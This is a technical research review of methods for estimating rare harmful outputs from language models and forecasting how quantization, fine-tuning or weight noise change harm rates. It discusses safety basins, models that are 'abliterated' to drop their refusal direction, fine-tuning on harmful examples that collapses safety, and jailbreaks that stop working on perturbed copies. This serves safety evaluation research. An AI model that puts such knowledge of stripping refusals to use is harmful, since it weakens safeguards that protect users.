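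The importance samplers beat quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler method, which fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the top logit, barely beat guessing the same constant for every token. But the scoring helped the importance samplers. They often returned zero, for which the chosen loss is undefined, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities, which someone estimating an unknown probability wouldn't have.

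Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + c)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant c keeps a zero estimate from causing an infinite loss, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. When c is negligible and α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate give the same loss. With α = 2, the formula becomes the older loss, for which a tenfold underestimate gives a loss 4.8 times as large as a tenfold overestimate does.

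Without the fitted curve, the importance samplers are penalized for their estimates of zero, and quadratic logit decomposition becomes the strongest baseline. Parulekar and Liu compare it with their own method, which fits a distribution to the activations, samples from it, and then works toward the target token in stages. At each stage they keep the samples closest to producing the token, copy them, move the copies at random, and raise the threshold for the next stage. This can split a one-in-a-million event into, for example, six successive one-in-ten events. At α = 1.5 their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

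The shape of the fitted distribution also mattered. In tuning, a Gaussian had a median loss about five times that of a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. The random moves also follow the gradient of the fitted log-density, which is a state score, so this language-model estimate does depend on one. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any prompt. Neither team tested a model with more than four layers.

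Eshra and colleagues similarly break a small probability into stages, but they search over prompts and don't need access to the model's internals.

Greedy decoding also changes the response formula. Averaging over many prompts smooths out the steps in each prompt's rate, so the failure rate has a useful slope. Let M be the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the failure happens when M > 0. If a weight change raises M at a rate m, which can differ between prompts, then

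slope of the failure rate = (density of M at 0) × (average of m over prompts with M = 0)

This is the thin slice at the threshold from the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck example. The weight score doesn't appear, and the developer has to estimate a continuous density far out in its tail.

With ordinary sampling, the population's harm rate is the average of P over prompts, and its log response is the average of the prompts' log responses, weighted by P. A few prompts with high P can dominate both. In the earlier Phi-4 example about xenophobic attitudes, if all 26 wordings are equally common, the worst paraphrase alone makes the average harm rate at least 0.7%, and the original wording's log response has little effect on the population's.

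Jones and colleagues study this second kind of rarity. They take the probability of a particular output on each of a limited set of queries, then use extreme value theory to extrapolate to the worst queries among the far larger number that users will send. The forecast is about rare prompts, even though each probability is over sampled answers. The assumed shape of the tail mattered here too. A log-normal fit moderately underestimated the extreme values and so severely underestimated how often bad queries would occur.

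The forecast applies to one fixed model. To use it after a weight change, a developer would first need the new probability for each test query, which the log response could in principle provide.

### One set of tail samples for every weight change

Harmful answers from any of the methods that fix the prompt can also be used to estimate the log response. Give each stored answer yᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) for importance sampling, or the final weight for the weighted ensemble. Then

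G = Σ wᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where the sums run over the harmful answers and ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the model's weights. G estimates the gradient of log P, so the log response in any direction v is the dot product G·v. The same G works for a 4-bit copy, an edited fact or a finished fine-tune.

Computing G takes one gradient per stored answer, and G has one number per model weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, G takes up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, as much as the model. Once G is computed, each new weight change requires only a dot product with it.

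G is less accurate for some directions than for others, because the scores of harmful answers may be similar in one direction and cancel in another. It is also unreliable if the developer uses it to choose the direction. Suppose 1,000 candidate changes all have a true log response of zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The candidate that looks safest will typically have an estimated log response of about −0.32. The developer should check that candidate's estimate with new samples.

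If the changed model already exists, the stored answers can give the full change in the harm rate instead of just its slope. Let rᵢ be the changed model's probability for answer yᵢ divided by the original's. Then

P(new)/P(old) ≈ Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Reweighting only requires running the changed model on each stored answer, which takes about a third as much compute as a gradient. For one known change, reweighting therefore uses less compute than linear response and is more accurate.

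Linear response takes less computation than reweighting when there are many weight changes to compare. With 1,000 stored answers and 1,000 candidate changes, reweighting requires loading 1,000 models and scoring all 1,000 answers under each. Linear response needs 1,000 gradients, one per answer, and 1,000 dot products, one per change. A developer could use it to narrow the list and then check the most promising candidates by reweighting.

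### How far can stored answers be reweighted?

Reweighting works only if the stored answers include the ones that matter under the new model. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples required is about

e^D

where D is the KL divergence from the distribution of interest to the distribution that supplied the samples. Well above this number the estimate is accurate, and well below it the estimate fails.

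When the rare event is a harmful answer, the target distribution is the model's own distribution restricted to harmful answers. If the samples come from the unmodified model, D = log(1/P) and e^D = 1/P, which is a million when P = 10⁻⁶.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) shows that with e^(D+t) samples, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus a term that grows with the chance of unusually large weights. That term is zero for direct sampling, so the theorem guarantees an average error of at most 10% with 10,000/P samples. The ordinary variance calculation shows that 100/P are enough, so the theorem is better for finding the threshold than for choosing an exact sample size.

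*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains why variance-based calculations can also give a much larger number than e^D. A few very large weights can make the variance infinite, while KL divergence can stay finite because it averages the logarithms of the weights.

For stored tail samples, D compares the changed model's harmful answers with the original model's harmful answers. D can be small even when the harm rate changes a lot. In the threshold model with a threshold of 5, a shift of 1 raises the harm rate 110-fold, but D is 0.02 because nearly all harmful answers still lie just above the threshold. A few stored answers would therefore predict the rise accurately.

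In the example with two routes to harm, D is 4.6 and e^D is 95, so 50 stored answers are too few and will probably all be of the common kind. The effective sample size can't be used to detect this problem. If all 50 answers are of the common kind and started with equal weights, every rᵢ equals 1, so the effective sample size is 50, its maximum, and the estimate shows no change. With too few samples, reweighting will usually underestimate the harm rate, because the answers with the largest weights are the most likely to be missing.

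Long answers make this worse. At a divergence of 0.1 per token, D reaches 20 over 200 tokens, and the threshold is e²⁰, or about 485 million stored harmful answers. At 0.01 per token, D is 2 and the threshold is about seven. As with token scores, a developer can omit from rᵢ any tokens that come after the outcome is certain. If the outcome is certain after the first ten tokens, D is 1 even at 0.1 per token.

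Angell et al., Dorman et al. and Liu et al. all tested their estimators on models with fixed weights, so their results don't show how well linear response or reweighting predicts a changed model's harm rate from the original model's tail samples.

The closest experiment changes the definition of the rare event instead of the model's weights. Liu and colleagues collected samples of stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused them to estimate how often the score was at least 3. The reference probability for the wider event was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted-ensemble estimates were off by 1 to 14%, while the estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' method were 61% and 58% too low, respectively. Those two methods had concentrated their samples on the original event and rarely produced stories with scores between 3 and 5.

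A weight change could cause the same problem by making a previously negligible kind of harm common. A direct test would be to collect tail samples from one model, use them to forecast the harm rates of several dozen rounded or fine-tuned copies, and then measure each copy's rate with new samples.

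## Does estimating a non-Gaussian score close the gap?

The GFDT weights each state by a quantity B that depends on the state score. The traditional approximation replaces that score with the score of a Gaussian. If B is wrong, the formula gives a wrong answer even with plenty of tail samples.

The error can be much larger than the factor of seven in the earlier Laplace example. Take a Pareto law with index 3, in which x is at least 1 and the probability of exceeding a is a⁻³. Such laws often describe wealth or insurance losses. This probability equals the threshold model's P = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ when the threshold a is about 152. Moving every x up by 1 then raises it by only 2%, because the true log response, which is the density at the threshold divided by P, is 3/a, or 0.02.

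The quasi-Gaussian formula uses B = (x − μ)/s², and this law has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. States beyond the threshold average about 228, so the formula gives a log response of about 300. This is 15,000 times too large because the true score, −4/x, shrinks toward zero as x increases, while the Gaussian score keeps growing in magnitude. Collecting more samples would reduce the noise in the estimate but would not correct this error.

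### Learning a score from noisy copies

Denoising score matching learns the score without first estimating the density. It takes a data point x, adds Gaussian noise to make x′ = x + σz, and trains a neural network to guess z from x′ alone. The best possible guess is the average of z among all noisy points that land at x′, and this average reveals the score:

∇log ρ_σ(x′) = −E[z | x′]/σ

The density of the noisy points, ρ_σ, is an average of Gaussian bumps of width σ, one centered on each data point x. The gradient of a bump at x′ is its height there times −(x′ − x)/σ², and this second factor equals −z/σ. Averaging these gradients over the bumps and dividing by ρ_σ gives the formula. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in many small steps, learn their scores this way.

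The result is the score of slightly blurred data. For a Gaussian with variance 1, adding noise with standard deviation σ changes the score from −x to −x/(1 + σ²), which is 0.25% too small in magnitude at σ = 0.05 and 20% too small at σ = 0.5.

KGMM (K-means Gaussian mixture modeling) finds the same average by clustering. In their work on forced responses, Giorgini and colleagues apply it to data rescaled to variance 1:

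1. Add noise to every data point and record each z.
2. Group the noisy points into clusters of near neighbors.
3. Average z within each cluster.
4. Multiply the average by −1/σ to get the score at the cluster's center.
5. Fit a small neural network to these values, which gives a score for every state.

(The paper prints −1/σ² in step 4, but −1/σ follows from the definition of z, and the team's later work uses it.)

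The clusters have to be small enough to follow the score as it changes and large enough to average out the noise. The recommended number of clusters grows as σ^(−d) in d dimensions, so halving σ in six dimensions multiplies it by 64. This limits KGMM to systems with few effective dimensions. The team used 348 clusters for a system with one variable and 30,309 for a system with six.

### Tests on means and moments

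Giorgini, Deck and colleagues (2024), in *Response Theory via Generative Score Modeling*, tested learned scores on three systems, each a field of values on a 32 × 32 grid. They trained a U-Net, a network designed for images, on snapshots of each system. They predicted how a small kick at one grid point would change the average at other points, and compared the predictions with simulations of the kicked system.

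The first system has Gaussian statistics, so the Gaussian formula was already right and the learned score matched it. The second is a version of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a mixture separating into two phases. Its density has two peaks, and the Gaussian formula overpredicted the response of neighboring points, while predictions from the learned score matched the simulations. The third is a two-dimensional fluid described by the Navier–Stokes equations. Its statistics are nearly Gaussian on such a coarse grid, but the learned score still improved on the Gaussian formula.

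The Allen–Cahn result shows that a Gaussian score can fail even for the mean. This is probably because a system whose distribution has two peaks flips between them slowly, which makes its correlations decay slowly. The Gaussian formula computes the response from these correlations, so it predicts that every kick has a lasting effect, although most small kicks fade while the system stays near one peak.

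The team also warns that with too little data or training time, the U-Net's response tends to match the Gaussian one, because the network has linear shortcut connections. A developer could mistake this match for evidence that the Gaussian formula is adequate.

Later work by Giorgini and colleagues extended the study of forced responses from the mean to the first four moments. They used three simplified climate models: a one-variable model of slow climate variability, a three-variable model of El Niño, and a six-variable model of an atmosphere that switches between flow patterns. In the one-variable and six-variable models, the Gaussian formula predicted the mean well but gave biased responses for the variance and the third and fourth moments, which measure lopsidedness and tail weight. In the El Niño model, where the perturbation cut the damping of wind bursts by 20%, the formula's predictions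 had visible errors for all four moments. Predictions with KGMM scores closely matched the reference responses in all three models.

Accurate moments do not guarantee accurate tail probabilities. If one millionth of the probability in a standard normal distribution moves from the center to just above 5, the fourth moment rises by 0.02%, which is too small a change for any experiment of this kind to detect. The probability of exceeding 5, however, rises by a factor of 4.5.

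The team rebuilds a full perturbed density from the predicted moments. It chooses the density with those moments that has the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond them. With four moments, the logarithm of this density is a polynomial of degree four, so the method fixes the shape of the far tail. In the one-variable climate model, the true log-density is also a polynomial of degree four, so the reconstruction looks better there than it would for, say, a Pareto tail.

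### Tests on tail probabilities

Giorgini and colleagues did test tail probabilities in their work on parameter calibration. Their first example is a noisy particle in a double well, with drift x − x³. The event is x > 2, which has a probability of about 0.5%. They changed the drift in four ways and computed the slope of the probability for each. The reference slopes come from recomputing the density directly.

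| Term added to the drift | Reference slope | Exact score | Gaussian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a uniform push) | 0.0099 | 0.0094 | 0.0081 |
| x | 0.0080 | 0.0086 | 0.0035 |
| x² | 0.0148 | 0.0155 | 0.0009 |
| −x³ | −0.0213 | −0.0237 | +0.0247 |

The exact score gives errors of 4% to 11%, which the team attributes to the finite length of the simulation. The Gaussian score works fairly well for a uniform push, but its slope for the x² term is 17 times too small, and for the −x³ term it predicts that the tail grows when the tail actually shrinks.

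The wrong sign seems to arise because B has a nonzero average when it should average to zero. With the Gaussian score, B averages about 1.2 for the −x³ term, because the double well has a smaller fourth moment than a Gaussian of the same variance. The response function then levels off at a constant instead of decaying, so its integral keeps growing for as long as the calculation runs. By a rough calculation, subtracting the average from B would correct the sign but leave the slope far too small.

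The second example tests a learned score on the one-variable climate model, with a threshold that the system exceeds about 3% of the time. For all five of the model's parameters, the slopes from the learned KGMM score were within 1.3% of those from the exact score. The Gaussian slopes were 26 to 76% too small for the four drift parameters and had the wrong sign for the noise strength. The slopes from both the exact and the learned score differed from a direct finite-difference estimate by 11 to 22%, so most of that difference can't come from learning the score.

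So for moderately rare events in one dimension, a learned score can remove nearly all of the Gaussian error. But the simulation was long enough to supply about 100,000 independent samples, and roughly 3,000 of them lay beyond the threshold. At a tail probability of one in a million, the same simulation would probably have no samples beyond the threshold.

More recent work studies larger systems. In *Score-Based Modeling of Effective Langevin Dynamics with State-Dependent Mobility*, Giorgini (2026) uses learned scores to model a 36-dimensional chain of magnetic spins and reports that the model reproduces the chain's stationary statistics and correlations over time. Neither result establishes accuracy for events as rare as one in a million.

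### Why a learned score is weakest in the tail

The training loss for denoising score matching is the mean squared error in predicting the noise z. Part of this error is unavoidable, and the rest is σ² times the squared error of the score, averaged over the noisy data. A region with probability P therefore contributes to the loss in proportion to P.

In the threshold model, a network that wrongly outputs a score of zero everywhere beyond 5 adds only about 8 × 10⁻⁶ to the mean squared error of the score. The mean square of the score is 1, so the training loss barely changes, but the predicted log response falls from 5.19 to zero.

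The training data usually end before the tail begins, so the network has to extrapolate. In the last step of KGMM, Giorgini and colleagues fit networks that use the smooth activation function Swish. Far from the training data, the output of such a network is nearly linear along any given direction. A linear score is the score of a Gaussian, so extrapolation can bring back the Gaussian assumption that the method was meant to remove.

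Clustering also suffers from the shortage of data. If a cluster contains m noisy points, the average of z has a standard error of about 1/√m, and dividing by σ = 0.05 increases this to 20/√m. Estimating a score near 5.2 to within 10% therefore takes about 1,500 points in the cluster. With one noisy copy per data point and P = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, collecting them takes about five billion samples. Raising σ to 0.5 reduces the requirement to about a dozen tail points, but the added blurring makes the score 20% too small.

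The usual check on a learned score wouldn't reveal these errors. Giorgini and colleagues simulate a particle that drifts along the learned score and see whether its distribution matches the data. They recommend this check when the response can't be measured directly. It is a good test of where most of the probability lies, but 100,000 samples contain almost no information about an event that happens once in a million.

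In *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, Yu and Yu (2026) prove how fast any method can learn a score from n samples when the error is averaged over the data. If the density falls off exponentially or faster, the mean squared error can shrink roughly as 1/n at a fixed noise level. If it falls off as a power law, the error shrinks more slowly, especially in high dimensions. For a tail with index 3, like the Pareto example, their rate implies that cutting the error tenfold takes about 22 times as much data in one dimension and about 22,000 times as much in ten. They explain that learning is slower because a power-law distribution spreads its samples thinly over a region that grows quickly with n.

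Their estimator's average error shrinks at essentially the best possible rate, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy in the tail. The estimator divides an estimated gradient by an estimated density, which is unstable where the density is tiny, so it sets the score to zero wherever the estimated density falls below a cutoff. For a standard normal distribution with a million samples and σ = 0.05, the cutoff lies about four standard deviations out, so the estimated log response at a threshold of 5 would be exactly zero. A nonzero score at that threshold would require about 100 million samples.

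### Does heavier-tailed noise help?

Diffusion models have a related problem: they often produce too few extreme examples. In *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024) argue that Gaussian noise is a likely cause, because in many dimensions nearly all of it lies at about the same distance from the origin, which leads models to neglect the tails. They replaced it with Student-t noise, which has power-law tails and a single parameter that controls how heavy they are. On high-resolution weather data, their models captured extremes significantly better than the standard version.

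Theory also gives a reason to distrust a Gaussian starting point. A diffusion model starts from pure noise, which stands in for heavily noised data. In *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) point out that heavy-tailed data stay heavy-tailed however much Gaussian noise is added, so a Gaussian start never has the right tail for such data. They keep the Gaussian noise but start generation from a separate model that has learned the tails of the noisy data.

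Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, question whether the benefits of heavy-tailed noise outweigh its drawbacks. They compare a Gaussian model with one whose noise comes from another power-law family. In the heavy-tailed model, the error from the starting point shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while in the Gaussian model it shrinks more slowly, as a power law. But the heavy-tailed model's training errors accumulate at every step, so with limited data the extra training error can cancel the gain.

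As a control, they ran each heavy-tailed model a second time with the network's output set to zero, so that any extremes came only from the noise and the sampling procedure. On synthetic data with 150 dimensions and 25,000 training examples, the trained Student-t model barely differed from its control, so it had learned almost nothing about the extremes it produced. On the same data, models with Gaussian noise did better than the heavy-tailed ones at around the one-in-10,000 level. On wildfire sizes, which are one-dimensional, both heavy-tailed models learned the tail from the same number of examples, which suggests that the problem in 150 dimensions was at least partly a lack of data.

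These results don't directly contradict those of Pandey and colleagues. Cherkaoui and colleagues used small networks and trained each final model once, whereas Pandey and colleagues worked with high-resolution weather maps. But the results do show that a realistic number of extreme samples is weak evidence of an accurate score, because the noise alone can produce them.

*Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026), by the same team, corrects the tail after training. On synthetic data, Gaussian-noise models were reasonably accurate up to about the one-in-10,000 level but produced too few extremes beyond it. The repair fits a Pareto tail to the distance from the origin, separately for 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples, and stretches the generated extremes until the two tails agree. This recovered much of the missing probability, although on the wildfire data it overcorrected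 far out in the tail.

A fitted tail could also replace a learned score in a response formula. If the tail is Pareto with index α, the log response to a uniform shift at threshold a is α/a. The standard estimate of α from 300 samples above some lower threshold has an error of about 6%, so in the Pareto example it would give the correct log response of 0.02 to within about 6%, without any samples beyond 152.

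But that accuracy depends on the tail having the assumed shape. A Pareto tail fitted to the top 6% of normally distributed data would give a log response of about 0.9 at a threshold of 5, where the true value is 5.19, so the rare event would look much less sensitive than it is.

### Where a language model might need a learned score

For an ordinary language model and a known weight change, the weight score can be computed exactly, so it doesn't have to be learned. A better score estimator addresses only one of the four ways a forecast can fail, a poorly estimated score, and in these models that failure can be avoided by computing the score directly.

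A state score does matter when a forecaster replaces text with continuous numbers. Suppose the prompts are random and the model decodes greedily, so each prompt produces a vector of activations x, and the failure occurs when x falls in some region. If a weight change moves each x by εu(x), the slope of the failure rate is P times the average of B over the failures. B is the same as in the GFDT, except that ρ is now the unknown density of the activations. The forecaster would have to learn the score of that density in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, for prompts that almost never occur. The theory and the experiments on diffusion models are least encouraging in this setting.

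The problem is much easier with a single harm margin. The earlier formula for greedy decoding needs only the density of the margin at the threshold and the average rate at which the weight change moves the margin there. Estimating the density is a one-dimensional tail problem, so a developer can compare several tail shapes and see how much the forecast depends on the choice. Parulekar and Liu's tuning results for activations suggest that the choice can matter a great deal. Estimating the rate still requires examples near the threshold, or an assumption that the margin moves there as it does elsewhere.

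The other possible use for an estimated score is in text-diffusion models, because they generally don't provide an exact probability for a finished answer. Some refine continuous word vectors, which have an ordinary state score. Others work directly on tokens and need the discrete substitute, which compares the probabilities of neighboring texts.

Even here, a developer may not need to learn a new score. Many of these models generate text through a long series of random draws, each with a probability the model computes. If the developer records every draw, the log-probability of the whole path is a sum of known terms, and its derivative with respect to ε, the path score, can replace S(y) in the covariance formula. The average path score over all the paths that lead to a given text equals S(y), so the slope estimate remains unbiased, although it is noisier.

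Some samplers decide which word to reveal next by ranking the model's confidence in each position. A small weight change can abruptly switch that ranking, much as it can switch a greedy answer, and the path score misses this effect. The path score also needs a record of the draws. A developer who has only the finished texts has to estimate their probabilities, and the estimate is likely to be least accurate for the rare harmful texts that matter most.

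## What happens when the weights of real models are perturbed?

No published study appears to have used the GFDT or the log response to forecast a language model's harm rate and then checked the forecast against the changed model. But researchers have perturbed the weights of many models and measured the results, which give some idea of how accurate such a forecast would be.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, come closest. They define a model's safety as the average score that a judge gives its answers to harmful prompts. They estimate the effect of a weight change by multiplying it by the gradient of that average, which is the linear formula. To get the gradient, they replace each sampled token with a weighted blend of tokens so that they can differentiate through the judge. The covariance formula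 avoids this approximation because it doesn't require differentiating the judge. Their approach could still have an advantage when harm is rare, because the judge's score is a probability and so even harmless answers provide some information about the gradient.

They use the gradient to rank weights by importance, not to forecast a harm rate. To check the ranking, they added random noise to the top-ranked weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted how many prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, got a harmful answer. Noise on the top 1% of weights raised the share of harmful answers from 15.3% to 59.1%, while noise on a random 1% raised it only to 15.6%. The ranking finds sensitive weights, but the experiment doesn't test the linear formula. The formula predicts no change on average, because the noise was as likely to increase a weight as to decrease it. Most of the 44-point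 rise therefore probably comes from higher-order terms.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also uses a first-order expansion from a model's initial weights to its fine-tuned ones, but it expands the loss on a training example instead of a harm rate.

### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) perturbed four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, by shifting those weights in random directions. They scaled each direction layer by layer, so that a perturbation of size 0.1 shifted each layer's weight vector by 10% of its length, and tested sizes from −0.5 to 0.5. At each size, the perturbed model answered 80 harmful prompts with nearly deterministic decoding. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

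The share of harmful answers hardly changed close to the original weights, then rose almost all at once further out. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a safety basin and found one in all four models. Their VISAGE score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the tested range. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored in the seventies. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) later applied the score to fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the most robust of which scored 56.

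In Peng and colleagues' experiments, scores on tests of knowledge and math peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on either side, so the team concluded that basins were specific to safety. But in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins for general knowledge, math and coding as well. They attribute the difference to how each team measured performance.

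Chen and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every weight in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. The noise level is the standard deviation of the change to a single weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 100% up to a noise level of 0.001, and the math and general knowledge scores stayed at 84% and 76% up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 88% without noise to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. The basin for Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that for the 7B model, while the 0.5B model barely had one.

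### What a flat score can hide

The safety scores could stay flat even if small random weight changes shifted the model's probabilities, because both teams gave each prompt a pass or a fail based on a single, essentially greedy answer. When Chen and colleagues used a score based on the probabilities the model assigns to text, the basin disappeared and the score changed smoothly with the noise.

A harm rate can rise a thousandfold while the pass/fail score stays the same. Suppose a refusal token leads a harmful token by 13.8 logits, which gives the harmful token a probability of about one in a million at temperature 1. If noise halves the lead to 6.9, the probability rises to about one in a thousand. The greedy answer is still a refusal, so the prompt still passes. Even if we sampled one answer to each of 80 such prompts, we would most likely see no harmful answers before or after the change.

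Peng and colleagues' tests with jailbreak prompts also suggest that the logits move inside a basin. Four of six jailbreaks that other researchers had developed against Llama 2 worked on the unperturbed model, but the jailbreaks worked much less often on some slightly perturbed copies. A successful jailbreak may leave the harmful token only just ahead of the refusal, so that a small shift in the logits puts the refusal first. Six prompts are very few, but the same kind of shift on ordinary harmful prompts would change the harm rate without changing the greedy answer.

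Chen and colleagues argue that basins are more than a thresholding effect. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, then repeated the request with nine noisy copies, using greedy decoding throughout. Every copy refused, but the wording varied, and one copy offered advice on cybersecurity instead. They call this "semantic stability". Some top tokens must have changed, so the basin can't just be a region where every greedy choice stays the same.

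The printed refusals support a narrower conclusion. They all open with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with", and differ only afterwards. If an answer's opening largely decides whether it is harmful, a threshold at the first few tokens would produce this pattern, because later words could vary without affecting the verdict. The example also uses only one prompt, and its noise level is hard to reconcile with the other results because the copies wrote fluent refusals at 0.01, although coding ability had vanished at 0.006.

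Averaging over a few random directions can also hide a change in the tail. Suppose P is the model's harm rate and log P is roughly linear in the weights. Gaussian noise in the weights then changes log P by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the noise level times the length of the gradient of log P. If that standard deviation is 3, the median noisy copy has the same harm rate as the original, but the average over copies is e^4.5, or about 90, times higher because of a few copies with very high harm rates. Peng and colleagues' VISAGE scores each use three random directions, which would probably miss such copies. A better test would estimate tail probabilities for many copies inside a basin, for instance with importance sampling.

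### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Weight changes made for a purpose don't point in random directions. Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction by repeatedly adjusting a weight change to increase the model's errors, while keeping it the same size as the random noise. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest size they plotted.

Linear response explains how a wide basin and a cliff can exist in the same model. The first-order change in log P depends only on how far the weights move along G, and in a space with seven billion dimensions, nearly all of a random move is at right angles to G. Noise of 0.003 per weight moves the model a distance of about 251, but typically only 0.003 of that is along G. A move straight along G has the same first-order effect at a length of 0.003, which is about 84,000 times shorter. The width of a basin in random directions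 is therefore very weak evidence of how the model will respond to a change that someone has optimized, even by accident.

Fine-tuning directions can fall anywhere between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the weight change from each of three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled its direction to match the random noise:

| Fine-tune | Effect of moving in that direction |
|---|---|
| Qwen's own long-context version | Similar to a random direction |
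| One epoch on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Narrower and steeper basin |
| Ten steps on harmful examples | Safety collapses quickly, other abilities survive |

The third model had learned to open its answers with "Sure, here is". It still kept its general abilities, so a developer can't use general test scores to rule out a large change in the harm rate.

They also compared the directions given by two sets of coding examples, one of safe code and one with deliberate security flaws. Training on the flawed code is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions. The basin for general knowledge was similarly wide in both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code.

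In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in Llama-2-7B. They defined an alignment direction as the safety-trained model's weights minus the base model's. Moving the weights far along this line preserved safety, but moving them in the direction of harmful fine-tuning quickly reduced it. They concluded that moves at right angles to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones and proposed penalizing them during training.

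That explanation is too broad, because almost every random direction is also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found wide basins in random directions. The danger must come from particular directions among those nearly at right angles. The penalty may still work, because it limits nearly all movement, including in the harmful directions. With 1,000 training examples and varying proportions of harmful ones, it reduced the average share of unsafe outputs from 21.5% to 4.1% without reducing accuracy on the task the model was learning.

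### What a basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that the size of a basin limits the damage from a weight change in any direction, including the worst one. The result applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all its weights before answering. Let p be the smoothed model's average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning moves the underlying weights by a distance D, the new smoothed score is at least

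Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The network doesn't have to be smooth, and it doesn't matter how D came about.

The proof uses an idea that also underlies the GFDT. Moving the center of the noise changes the probability of each set of weights, so we can differentiate the noise's density instead of the network. Here the state score is that of a Gaussian the developer chose, so it is known exactly.

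The guarantee is very weak in practice. With the settings Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-7B (σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9), the guaranteed score is 61% after the weights move by 0.003 and only 2% after they move by 0.01. Their Alpaca fine-tune with the higher learning rate moved the weights by 3.14, and Qwen's long-context version is 152 away from the standard model. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tunes fall outside the guaranteed region, and suggest that they do less damage than the bound allows because they don't follow the worst direction.

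The same bound also limits harm. If the smoothed model's harm rate is q, a weight change of size D can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + D/σ). For q = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, a change of 0.2σ allows a 2.77-fold rise and a change of σ allows a 110-fold rise. The threshold model gave these same figures because it describes the worst case, in which all the harmful weight settings lie beyond a flat boundary and the change moves the noise distribution straight toward it.

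Two further problems limit the bound's use for rare harm. First, the developer has to show that q is small. If 100,000 noisy answers contain no failures, a test like the one Chen and colleagues use shows only that q is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Second, the noise can itself cause harm. If it makes one copy in 10,000 stop refusing, q is about 10⁻⁴, even if the original model's harm rate is one in a billion.

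### Is log P a straight line?

A method called logit path extrapolation provides some of the best evidence for log-linear extrapolation. It uses a second version of the model in which harmful answers are common. In the 2026 test, the original model was Qwen 3 4B, and the less safe version was an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing. At each token, the method blends the two models' logits:

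blended logits = m × original + (1 − m) × less safe

Setting m = 0 gives the less safe model and m = 1 gives the original. The method then has four steps:

1. Starting near the original model, lower m in steps of 0.05 until at least half the sampled answers comply with the harmful request.
2. Move back toward the original, sampling more answers at each m, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate.
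4. Extend the line to m = 1.

For example, if 10% of answers comply at m = 0.5 and 1% at m = 0.7, the line predicts about 0.03% at m = 1. A straight line through the rates themselves would predict −12.5%.

The test used 200 HarmBench prompts at temperature 1. Where compliance was below 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in m. For prompts that had drawn no harmful answers in 100 samples, the method matched plain sampling at identifying which would draw at least one in 100,000, while using up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, although the importance sampling baseline drew directly from the abliterated model, without tuning the proposal as Angell and colleagues do.

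This supports log-linear extrapolation because the logits along the path change in proportion to m, as in the earlier three-token example. The curvature of log P is then the variance of the scores among harmful answers minus a saturation term. A nearly straight line, even over changes far too large for the linear formula, means that both terms are small or roughly cancel. The line bends as compliance approaches 100% because the rate cannot exceed that limit.

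This evidence is limited to one pair of models. The path also blends logits, whereas a real edit or fine-tune changes weights, and logits are not a linear function of weights. Kaya's family of models, built from multiples of a real rounding error, would be a natural place to look for the same straight line in weight space. The 30-fold saving is also for ranking prompts, and estimates that were all ten times too high would rank them equally well.

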